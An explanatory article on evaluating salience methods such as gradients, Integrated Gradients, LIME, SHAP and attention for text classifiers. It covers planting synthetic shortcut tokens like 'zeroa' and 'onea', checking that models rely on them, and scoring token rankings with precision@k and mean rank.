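# Planted shortcut tokens in text classification as tests of salience methods

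## What are planted shortcut tokens and salience methods?

A salience method scores each word of a text by its importance to a machine-learning model's prediction about that text. Developers read the scores, usually as coloured highlights, to find out what a model learned from its training data. But two methods can score the same prediction in opposite ways, so experimenters test them with planted shortcut tokens. These are made-up words added to the training data so that they reveal the correct answer. The experimenter trains a model that relies on these words, then checks whether a salience method ranks them highest.

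Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example of the disagreement in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They ran a sentence from a collection of film reviews through a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, then scored the sentence's words with four common methods. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it somewhere in the middle. If a developer suspected that the model had come to link certain people's names with good reviews, the sentence could count for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used. In a blog post with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022), who co-wrote the paper, show "eastwood" again, but one of the two lowest scores has moved to mid-range. That score comes from LIME, which draws random samples and has several settings, so either could be the cause.

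Practitioners often find that explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

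### From text to prediction

The models in question are text classifiers: programs that take in a text and choose one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative. A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then swaps each token for an embedding, a list of numbers (typically a few hundred) that stands for the token inside the model and that training adjusts. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the embeddings of a text with $n$ tokens. The rest of the network turns them into a single number for a class $c$, the logit $f_c(x_{1:n})$, which can take any value. For a choice between two labels, the sigmoid function squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

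$$p = \sigma(f_c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_c}}$$

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 4 means about 98%. Raising the logit from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points. So when a model is confident, it can matter a good deal whether a salience method uses the logit or the probability.

Most experiments in this field use two kinds of classifier. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the tokens one at a time, once from each end, and keeps a running memory. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, processes all tokens at once in a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's representation with information from the other tokens. BERT first learns from a large body of unlabelled text, and developers then train it further on their task.

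### Faithful and plausible scores

A highlight may look convincing but have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction and acts on it.

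An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. So neither better decisions by users nor their approval of the highlights proves faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

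How to measure faithfulness is still an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### How the methods compute a score

The oldest idea is to use the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to its input:

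$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})$$

The vector $g_i$ holds the rate at which the logit would change if a number in token $i$'s embedding changed slightly, with one rate for each number. A token has a few hundred such rates, so the method must combine them into one score. Grad-L2 uses the vector's length, $s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. Other versions add up the absolute values (the L1 norm) or take the mean, in which positive and negative rates cancel. A length is never negative, so Grad-L2 doesn't show whether a token pushed towards the predicted label or away from it.

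Gradient times Input keeps the sign. It multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

Gradient times Input is modeled on ordinary linear regression, where a variable's coefficient times its value is its share of the prediction. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and a token's gradient is $(3, -4)$. Its Grad-L2 score is 5 whatever its embedding is. Its Gradient times Input score is $12 - 12 = 0$ if the embedding is $(4, 3)$, and $-25$ if the embedding is $(-3, 4)$. The same token can therefore rank first by one score and last by the other, even when both are calculated correctly.

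Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A confident classifier's output can be flat in the same way.

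Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, an input $b$ that represents the absence of information, and walks in a straight line to the real input. In practice one takes $m$ steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, with fine enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

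The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. For images it is often a black picture. Text has no obvious equivalent, and Bastings and colleagues list all-zero vectors, the average embedding, and the embeddings of the special tokens that stand for an unknown or a hidden word as options. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a feature that matters against one baseline can become irrelevant against another.

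The choice between logit and probability can also affect the token ranking. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. At a single input, that factor is the same for every token, so Grad-L2 and Gradient times Input rank the tokens identically either way. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, the factor changes, so steps where $p$ is near 0.5 get more weight than steps where it is near 0 or 1, and the ranking can shift.

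LIME does without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier whose outputs one can observe. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random subset of words missing, and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. It then fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which words are still there. The fit minimises

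$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of words in the explanation small. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$, which is positive if the output tends to drop when the word is missing. The user has to choose how to remove a word (by deleting it or replacing it with a special token) and how many copies to make. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

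SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the tokens. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ the output one would expect from the model knowing only the tokens in a subset $S$. The score of token $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

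The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in the expected output when token $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the tokens one at a time. A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so in practice one uses a sample. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with no penalty and a particular set of weights, and Lundberg and Lee prove that the resulting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In their framework, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

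Attention weights are of another kind, since they are numbers that the model computes anyway. In each layer of BERT, every token has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, both of length $d$, and the weight of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights for token $i$ add up to 1, and they set the mixture of the other tokens' information that goes into its next representation. Using these weights to measure importance requires picking or combining tables of them, because the standard BERT has 144, 12 in each of 12 layers. Attention rollout, one way to combine them, averages each layer's table $A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for what passes through the layer unmixed, and multiplies the results across the layers: $\prod_{\ell} (A^{(\ell)} + I)/2$. In their survey of the field in *Local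 Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount the deeper objection that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the prediction does not single out one set of weights as the explanation. Other researchers reply that attention can still be one plausible account among several.

The formulas help explain why the methods disagree about "eastwood", since they compute different quantities. Sometimes no method is objectively better than another. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the whole path. The Shapley rule gives each variable half, because the output rises only when the second variable is added, whichever one that is. Both sets of credits sum to the change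 in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer until one specifies one's assumptions.

A developer looking for a fault in a model wants to know which words the model depends on, and most salience methods are presented as a way to find out.

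### Shortcuts in real data

The fault is often a shortcut, which Bastings and colleagues define as a decision rule that a model has learned from its training data but that one does not expect to hold when the data change slightly. For example, many IMDB film reviews end with a rating, such as "3 out of 10", so a model that has to tell positive reviews from negative ones can often do so by using the rating.

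Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) found a model doing this in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. Their classifier was RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and it labelled 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. Their program searches for a small edit to a text that changes the classifier's prediction. One review praised a war film's acting, characters and comic moments, and ended with "7/10". The program changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative.

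To see whether this was a fluke, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 of 5,000 reviews for which the program had needed to change at most 5% of the words. When it made a review negative, the tokens it removed most often, relative to how often they occur, were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". Ross and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a numerical rating. Because the 902 reviews were chosen for needing only small changes, they don't show how the model handles the others. Relying on ratings is still a weakness, since a review that quotes a friend's "3 out of 10" before disagreeing with it could easily mislead such a model. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports a similar weakness in sentiment models trained only on original IMDB reviews, which did well on other original reviews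 but failed on ones that people had revised to reverse the verdict.

A single word can sometimes serve as a shortcut for a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup posts, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages outside the training set. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", which came from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

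The film ratings are a harder test for a salience method than this. A "3" alone gives no information about a film, and neither do "out", "of" and "10" when they are far apart. Only the combination is informative, but a salience method gives each token a single number and cannot show that two tokens count only together.

### Why natural text cannot settle the matter

A success such as "Posting" is weak evidence that a salience method works. The developers could confirm that shortcut by counting words, but they could not count the shortcuts the method missed, because nobody has a list of the shortcuts a model learned from real data. Similarly, the text alone doesn't show whether the model relied on "eastwood". The model's parameters can be inspected, but the standard BERT has over a hundred million of them, with no labels to show what each one does.

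Researchers have tried various substitutes for the missing answer. Some ask people to mark the important words, which measures plausibility. Others delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the predicted probability drops sharply, in which case the words presumably mattered. But a text with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of let them tell apart three causes of a bad result: damage from altering the input, a model that behaves oddly, and a salience method that is wrong. They argued from axioms instead. Deletion tests are also hardly neutral, since LIME itself works by removing words.

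Even the evidence from the film ratings has this kind of problem. The model's predictions did flip, but the program that found the flips chooses where to edit by looking for tokens with large gradients, so its list of edited words isn't a fair basis for comparing gradient methods with others. Bastings and colleagues report that earlier work had evaluated salience methods against human reasoning, gradients, changes in probability and simpler stand-in models, and had reached different recommendations.

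The experimenter plants nonsense words such as "zeroa" and "onea" that fix the label of the texts they appear in, then confirms that the trained model relies on them. This way, the experimenter decides in advance what the model learns instead of having to guess. The important tokens in those texts are then known, but not how much credit each deserves, so this test could not decide between the two ways of dividing $\min(x_1, x_2)$. It is still enough for the developer's purpose. If the model's decision depends on "zeroa" and a method ranks twenty other words above it, someone reading the highlights will miss the shortcut, whatever quantity the method computes.

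## How is a shortcut planted, and how is the model's use of it checked?

Bastings and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a rule that links special tokens to the label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the special tokens, set the labels as the rule prescribes, and add the results to the original dataset. Also build a separate test set in which every text follows the rule.
3. Train two models of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the original data alone.
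4. Measure the accuracy of both models, to verify that the first one relies on the special tokens.
5. Run each salience method on the first model and rank the tokens of every text in the synthetic test set.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The scores from the last two steps mean little if something went wrong in the first four.

### The three rules

Bastings and colleagues tried three rules, all for tasks with two labels, 0 and 1. In the single-token rule, "zeroa" means label 0 and "onea" means label 1, wherever they occur in the text. In the token-in-context rule, they have this effect only if a third word, "contoken", is somewhere in the same text. In the ordered-pair rule, the text contains both "zeroa" and "onea", and whichever comes first gives the label. Under each rule, the positive review "a charming and fun movie" (label 1) can turn into a negative one:

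| Rule | Rewritten review | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | a charming and zeroa fun movie | 0 |
| Token in context | a charming contoken and zeroa fun movie | 0 |
| Ordered pair | a charming and zeroa fun onea movie | 0 |

Filippova and Ebert use the ordered-pair version as the example in their blog post. If "zeroa" and "onea" swapped places, the label would be 1.

The rules imitate shortcuts that researchers have found in real classifiers. Filippova and Ebert mention classifiers of abusive comments that treat words for social groups as signs of abuse, and models that treat a negation as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. One word is enough in both cases, but the film ratings need several words in the right order, and the two-token rules are a simple version of that. Bastings and colleagues don't claim to have covered the most important kinds of shortcut, because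 researchers still know too little about what models learn from the standard datasets. A model might also learn that a word matters only if it occurs exactly three times, or that two words matter only within five tokens of each other, and an experimenter could plant those rules in the same way.

### Building the mixed data

To make a synthetic example under the ordered-pair rule, the experimenters draw a random review from the source data, choose a random order for the two special words, insert them at random positions in that order, and overwrite the label to match. Because the order is random, the new label doesn't depend on the review's original content. An enthusiastic review is as likely to get label 0 as label 1, and only the planted words can predict which. Adding the synthetic examples makes the dataset 20% larger, so about one example in six is synthetic.

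"Zeroa" and "onea" are new entries in the model's vocabulary and occur nowhere in the source data, so no original example can contradict the rule. An existing word would also work if there were no counterexamples. To make "not" a sign of a negative review, for instance, the experimenter would have to ensure that no positive review contained it.

Some of the ordinary examples also get a special word but keep their label. In the ordered-pair data, "a charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive. These decoys are meant to stop the model from learning a simpler rule in place of the two-token one. If "zeroa" appeared only with "contoken" in the token-in-context data, "zeroa" alone would predict label 0 perfectly. The model would not need "contoken", and a low salience score for "contoken" could be correct. In the ordered-pair data, a model that reads from left to right could choose a label at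 the first special word and ignore the second. A model that uses either of these simpler rules will misclassify many of the decoys in the training data.

The texts come from three English datasets. SST2 (from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) consists of sentences from film reviews that average 20 tokens. The IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, so there are many more ordinary words that a salience method could mistakenly rank above the planted ones. Both datasets have equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The third, Toxicity, consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. One toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, whereas the label of a film review depends on its overall verdict. Bastings and colleagues trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the nine combinations of three datasets and three rules.

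### Checking that the model learned the rule

A model may not learn a planted rule. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that tests on synthetic data only make sense if one can reasonably assume that the model learned the intended reasoning. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small neural network that violates this assumption because its decision boundary disagrees with the importance scores built into its training data. A salience method that described this network correctly would score poorly when tested against those importance scores.

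Bastings and colleagues ran both models on the synthetic test set. Across the nine test sets, the lowest score of a mixed-data model was 99.8% for the LSTM and 99.7% for BERT, and most scored 100%. This indicates that the mixed-data models learned the rule and apply it to new texts. The original-data models scored 50%, no better than chance, which indicates that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.

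The planted words must also influence the prediction more than the rest of the text does. In about half of the synthetic texts, the random label contradicts the text's original label. Even if the worst BERT model made all its errors on these texts, it would still have followed the planted words in 99.4% of them. In the other half, the planted words and the original text indicate the same label, so the text's own words may well have contributed to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on a second test set, in which every label contradicts the original one.

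Hu, Kong and Tu (2023), in *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification*, reused the protocol for a model that labels the phrases of a text as well as the whole text. Their shortcuts had four tokens, and 20% of the data was synthetic. The two checks gave 100% and about 50%, similar to the earlier results. They also note that a random label still agrees with the text about half the time.

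Every text in the synthetic test set contains a complete shortcut, so a high score on it doesn't show how the model handles an incomplete one, which matters for the two-token rules.

The mixed-data models should also do about as well as the original-data models on the unmodified test sets, since otherwise the planting would have produced a less realistic model. Averaged over the three rules, their accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, trained an LSTM on IMDB five times, and the 95% confidence interval around its average score ran from 89.3 to 90.4. The comparison is less informative on Toxicity, because a model that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 91% of the time, and even without planted words the LSTM reached only 92.5% and BERT 93.2%.

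### Capping the score of a model that ignores the planted feature

Bastings and colleagues train a second model to find out how well a model can do without the planted words. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, calculate this instead. Before they plant anything, they weaken the link between the inputs and the labels by keeping each example's label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then plant a feature that agrees with the new label.

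Consider a model that ignores the planted feature but recognises the original label every time. Its answer matches the new label with probability $r$. If $r$ is below one half, the model does better by always giving the opposite answer, which is right with probability $1-r$. Without the planted feature, then, no model can have an expected accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

The cap is 80% when $r = 0.8$ and 50% when $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content of the input doesn't help predict the label. A model whose expected accuracy is above the cap must be using the planted feature.

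On a finite test set, a model could beat the cap by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the probability of this. If the test set has $N$ examples, a model that ignores the planted feature reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more with a probability of at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

This is the chance of at least $pN$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p^*$. In their text experiments, the labels are completely random ($r = 0.5$) and the test set has 1,000 reviews. A model that ignores the planted words gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 15.8$. The bound is about 0.0009 for 550 right answers and about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ for 600. The actual models got over 970 right, for which the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-244}$. A model can also clearly exceed a higher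 cap. With $r = 0.8$, the bound for 850 right answers is about 0.00003.

A model that beats the cap must be using the planted feature, but it may be using other features too. With $r = 0.8$, a model that scores 85% may get most of its right answers from the ordinary content. To be sure that the model relies almost entirely on the planted feature, one needs $r$ close to 0.5 and an accuracy close to 100%.

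Zhou and colleagues reassign the labels because they found a fault in earlier work. Adebayo and colleagues had made pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Their model was highly accurate on the background alone, so they held that a correct salience map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could also classify the pictures from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct. Bastings and colleagues make a similar criticism of Data Staining, an earlier test that planted single words. In their view, it did not strongly guarantee that these words were the model's most important clues.

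The synthetic examples of Bastings and colleagues don't have this fault, because their labels are unrelated to the text, as with $r = 0.5$. The other five sixths of the data keep their true labels, so the model also has to learn the real task. Bastings and colleagues chose this mixture to approximate real use, where a model has to learn both simple and complex patterns to do well. The text models of Zhou and colleagues have nothing to learn except the planted words, which makes their reliance on those words easier to prove but also makes them less like models a developer would deploy.

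### When the absence of a word is evidence

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a model can use the absence of a planted feature. They imagine pictures with a watermark at the top edge if the label is positive and at the bottom edge if it is negative. A model could classify a picture as negative because the top edge has no watermark. A salience map that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct, but a test that looked only for the visible watermark would count it as wrong.

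To avoid this, they define the effective region of a manipulation $m_l$ as the set of input features that it changes. If $q(m_l, x)$ is the input $x$ after the manipulation, the region is

$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the manipulations in the experiment, whichever label they belong to:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

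In the watermark example, the joint region covers both edges. A test should give credit for anything inside this region, because nothing outside it can explain accuracy above the cap.

A salience method can highlight the pixels where a missing watermark would have been, but a missing word leaves no token to highlight. Suppose an experimenter planted "onea" only in the positive reviews. The model could call a review negative because "onea" was missing, and then no ranking of the words in that review would be right. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing existing words, so that reviews with either label contain a word to highlight.

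Bastings and colleagues give each label its own word in the single-token rule. Test results show that the models use "onea" rather than just predicting label 1 whenever "zeroa" is missing. Ordinary reviews contain neither word, and the models label most of them correctly, so they must judge reviews without "zeroa" by their content. A model that ignored "onea" would also judge synthetic reviews containing "onea" by their content, and would be right about half the time. It would then score near 75% on the synthetic test set, but even the worst model reached 99.7%.

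### Planting a rule in ordinary words

A token like "zeroa" would not normally appear in a film review. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) want planted rules that could plausibly occur in real data. They propose a shared collection of models with known faults that researchers could use to compare how much different explanations help people find the faults. Somewhat confusingly, they call the planted rule itself a "decoy".

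Three quantities describe a rule $d$. Let $X$ be the dataset and $X^d$ the examples that contain the planted feature. The rule's applicability is the number of these examples, $a_d = |X^d|$, and its coverage is their share of the dataset, $c_d = a_d/|X|$. Its productivity $p_d$ is the largest share of $X^d$ that has the same label, so a productivity of 1 means that every example with the feature has the same label. In the single-token data of Bastings and colleagues, "zeroa" has a productivity of 1 and a coverage of about 8%, since about half of the synthetic examples contain it.

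Idahl and colleagues say a planted rule should be adoptable and natural. An adoptable rule is one that a model will in fact learn. It has to be common enough, and either simpler than the other ways of solving the task or considerably more productive. It also has to suit the model, since a model that ignores word order can't learn a rule about positions. A natural rule is one that could occur in real data and that a person reading the examples wouldn't easily spot. If people could easily spot it, nobody would need an explanation method. Idahl and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset in which the word "text" at a random place marks positive sentences and "video" marks negative ones. The sentences are ungrammatical, and a reader who sees several will probably notice, though "zeroa" is even less natural.

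In their own example, they planted a shortcut without changing the text of any sentence. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the Stanford film-review data, so that "movie" always went with a positive label. They then trained BERT on the remaining sentences and tested it on all the test sentences containing "movie". Its accuracy was 47.5%, about chance, although the rule affected fewer than 3.3% of the examples.

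Idahl and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy on the original data as the sign that a model has learned the rule, whereas Bastings and colleagues want that accuracy to stay the same. The former plant "movie", which occurs in the original reviews, where the rule often gives the wrong answer. The latter plant "zeroa", which never occurs there. The drop is much weaker evidence than a score of 99.7% on texts with random labels, because it shows that "movie" misled the model but not how consistently the model followed the rule.

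### Objections to the design

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) argues that studies with planted shortcuts cover only extreme cases and so offer limited insight into what shortcuts do. This is a fair description, since "zeroa" in the single-token data decides the label of every text it appears in, which few real words do. Bastings and colleagues accepted this limitation so that they could be certain which tokens matter. It is harder to tell how much a prediction depends on a word such as "movie", which has its own meaning and words it usually appears with.

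An extreme case is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a method can't find a word that determines the label on its own, there is little reason to trust it with subtler ones, though a method that passes may still miss those. A failure could also be misleading, because the planted word is new to the model. BERT learned the embeddings of ordinary words from a huge amount of text, but it has to learn the embedding of "zeroa" from the planted examples alone. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients both use the embedding in their scores, so if it is unusual, they might do better or worse on the new word than on a familiar one.

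Madsen and colleagues consider planting the most valid of the approaches they reviewed. But they warn that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted correlation than on examples without one, and that the explanations would then differ too. On their view, the test can only show whether a method detects known spurious correlations. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that the results of Bastings and colleagues vary with the model and the task. If so, developers can't assume that a result from a model with planted words will hold for their own model and dataset.

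Developers want to find spurious correlations, which partly answers the objection. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the protocol for each new combination of model and task, and Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" on models that are guaranteed to use known features before they analyse the real one. These steps account for differences between architectures and between datasets, but they don't fully answer the objection. The developer still tests the salience method on a specially trained copy and has to assume that the real model processes its unknown shortcut in a similar way, which no one can check without already knowing the shortcut.

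All the results of Bastings and colleagues come from one training run per model, whereas Madsen and colleagues average their results over five runs and report confidence intervals. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, even when both are accurate. After Zhou and colleagues saw attention weights differ widely between their three text models, they trained each model ten more times. Accuracy was above 97% in every run, but the tidy pattern of attention that one model had shown in the first run did not persist.

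The nine combinations partly make up for this, because a pattern that holds in all nine is unlikely to be due to chance in training. A small gap between two methods on a single dataset could easily be due to chance. More runs would have been feasible, since Bastings and colleagues ran all their experiments in 35 hours on specialised Google chips, and five runs of everything would have taken about a week.

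## How are token rankings scored against the planted tokens?

To compare a method's token rankings with the planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues use two numbers: precision@k and mean rank.

### Precision and mean rank

Precision@k is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that are among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. Write $D$ for the synthetic test set, $G(x)$ for the planted tokens in text $x$, and $T_r(x)$ for the $r$ highest-ranked tokens of that text. Then

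$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

The single-token rule has $k = 1$, so precision is the share of texts in which the planted token ranks first. The two-token rules have $k = 2$.

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to have covered every planted token. In each text, that is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token:

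$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{\, r : G(x) \subseteq T_r(x) \,\}$$

Take an invented review of ten tokens, "a slow and zeroa clumsy film with onea fine music". Under the ordered-pair rule its label is 0, because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Suppose a salience method gives the tokens these scores, where a positive score means a push towards label 0:

| Position | Token | Score |
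|---|---|---|
| 1 | zeroa | 0.90 |
| 2 | clumsy | 0.60 |
| 3 | slow | 0.50 |
| 4 | film | 0.30 |
| 5 | a | 0.25 |
| 6 | with | 0.10 |
| 7 | and | 0.05 |
| 8 | music | −0.20 |
| 9 | fine | −0.40 |
| 10 | onea | −0.70 |

The top two tokens are "zeroa" and "clumsy". Only "zeroa" is planted, so precision@2 is 0.5. The other planted token, "onea", is last in the list of ten, so the rank is 10. If the method put both planted tokens on top in a second review, its mean precision over the two reviews would be 0.75 and its mean rank would be 6.

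The formula for mean rank printed by Bastings and colleagues doesn't match their description of it. It gives the $r$ that minimises $|T_r(x) \setminus G(x)|$, the number of ordinary tokens among the top $r$. That number never falls as $r$ increases, so the formula would give every text a rank of 1, however bad the ranking. The published ranks go up to 243, so the error is evidently in the printed formula and not in the calculations. Reversing the set difference gives $|G(x) \setminus T_r(x)|$, the number of planted tokens not in the top $r$. In the example, this number first reaches zero at $r = 10$, which is the correct rank.

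The best possible mean rank is $k$, because two tokens can't both be first. A mean rank of 2 is therefore perfect for a two-token rule but not for the single-token rule. The Python machine learning library scikit-learn implements this measure as *coverage_error*. The example in its documentation has one item with a single true label and another with two. Both rankings are perfect, and the result is 1.5.

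The scoring needs a rule for ties, because LIME's penalty on long explanations can leave many words with a score of exactly zero. If a method gave "zeroa" a positive score and every other token zero, "onea" would share positions 2 to 10 with eight ordinary words. scikit-learn would put it at the worst of these positions, 10. Breaking the tie at random would put it at 6 on average, and a lenient rule would put it at 2, making the ranking look perfect.

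### What a random ranking would score

If a method ranked the $n$ tokens of a text at random, each planted token would land in the top $k$ with probability $k/n$. The expected precision is therefore $k/n$.

For the expected rank, think of the $k$ planted tokens as dividers. They split the $n-k$ ordinary tokens into $k+1$ groups, and in a random ranking each group has the same expected size, $(n-k)/(k+1)$. All the groups except the bottom one lie above the lowest planted token, so its expected position is

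$$k + k \cdot \frac{n-k}{k+1} = \frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}$$

With ten tokens, two of them planted, a random ranking averages a precision of 0.2 and a rank of about 7.3. The invented ranking has a precision of 0.5, which is better than chance, and a rank of 10, which is worse.

Bastings and colleagues also scored a random ranking, and its scores are close to the values the formulas give. SST2 sentences average 20 tokens, or 21 with one planted token and 22 with two. At these lengths, the formulas give a precision of 0.05 and a rank of 11 for the single-token rule, and 0.09 and about 15 for a two-token rule. The random ranking got 0.06 and 11 for the single-token rule, and 0.10 and 16 for the token-in-context rule.

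Precision is slightly high because the texts vary in length and a lucky hit is more likely in a short one. With one planted token, a text of 10 tokens and a text of 30 have chance levels of 0.10 and 0.03. Their average is 0.067, whereas two texts of 20 tokens would give 0.05. Expected rank grows in proportion to $n+1$, so its average over texts depends only on their average length. The remaining gap of about one position could come from rounding, luck, or the average length being approximate.

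One can also estimate the length of the texts by solving the rank formula for text length. On IMDB, the random ranking had a mean rank of 120 with one planted token and 161 with two, and both figures imply about 240 tokens per review. On Toxicity, the corresponding mean ranks of 27 and 36 both imply about 53 tokens per text.

These differences in length make it misleading to compare mean ranks across datasets. With two planted tokens, a mean rank of 20 is worse than chance on SST2 but far better than chance on IMDB. A few long texts can also distort the average within one dataset. If a method ranks the planted tokens perfectly in 99 texts but puts one at position 500 in the hundredth, its mean rank rises from 2 to about 7, while its precision barely changes.

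### Why a precision of 0.5 is ambiguous

With two planted tokens, let $q_1$ be the share of texts in which one of them, say "zeroa", is in the top two, and $q_2$ the share in which "onea" is. Then

$$\text{precision@}2 = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}$$

A method that always finds "zeroa" and never finds "onea" has a precision of 0.5, and so does a method that finds both tokens in half of the texts and neither in the rest. The first method's top two tokens never show the whole rule, so a developer may wrongly conclude that "zeroa" works alone. With the second method, a developer would probably discover the pair after reading a handful of texts.

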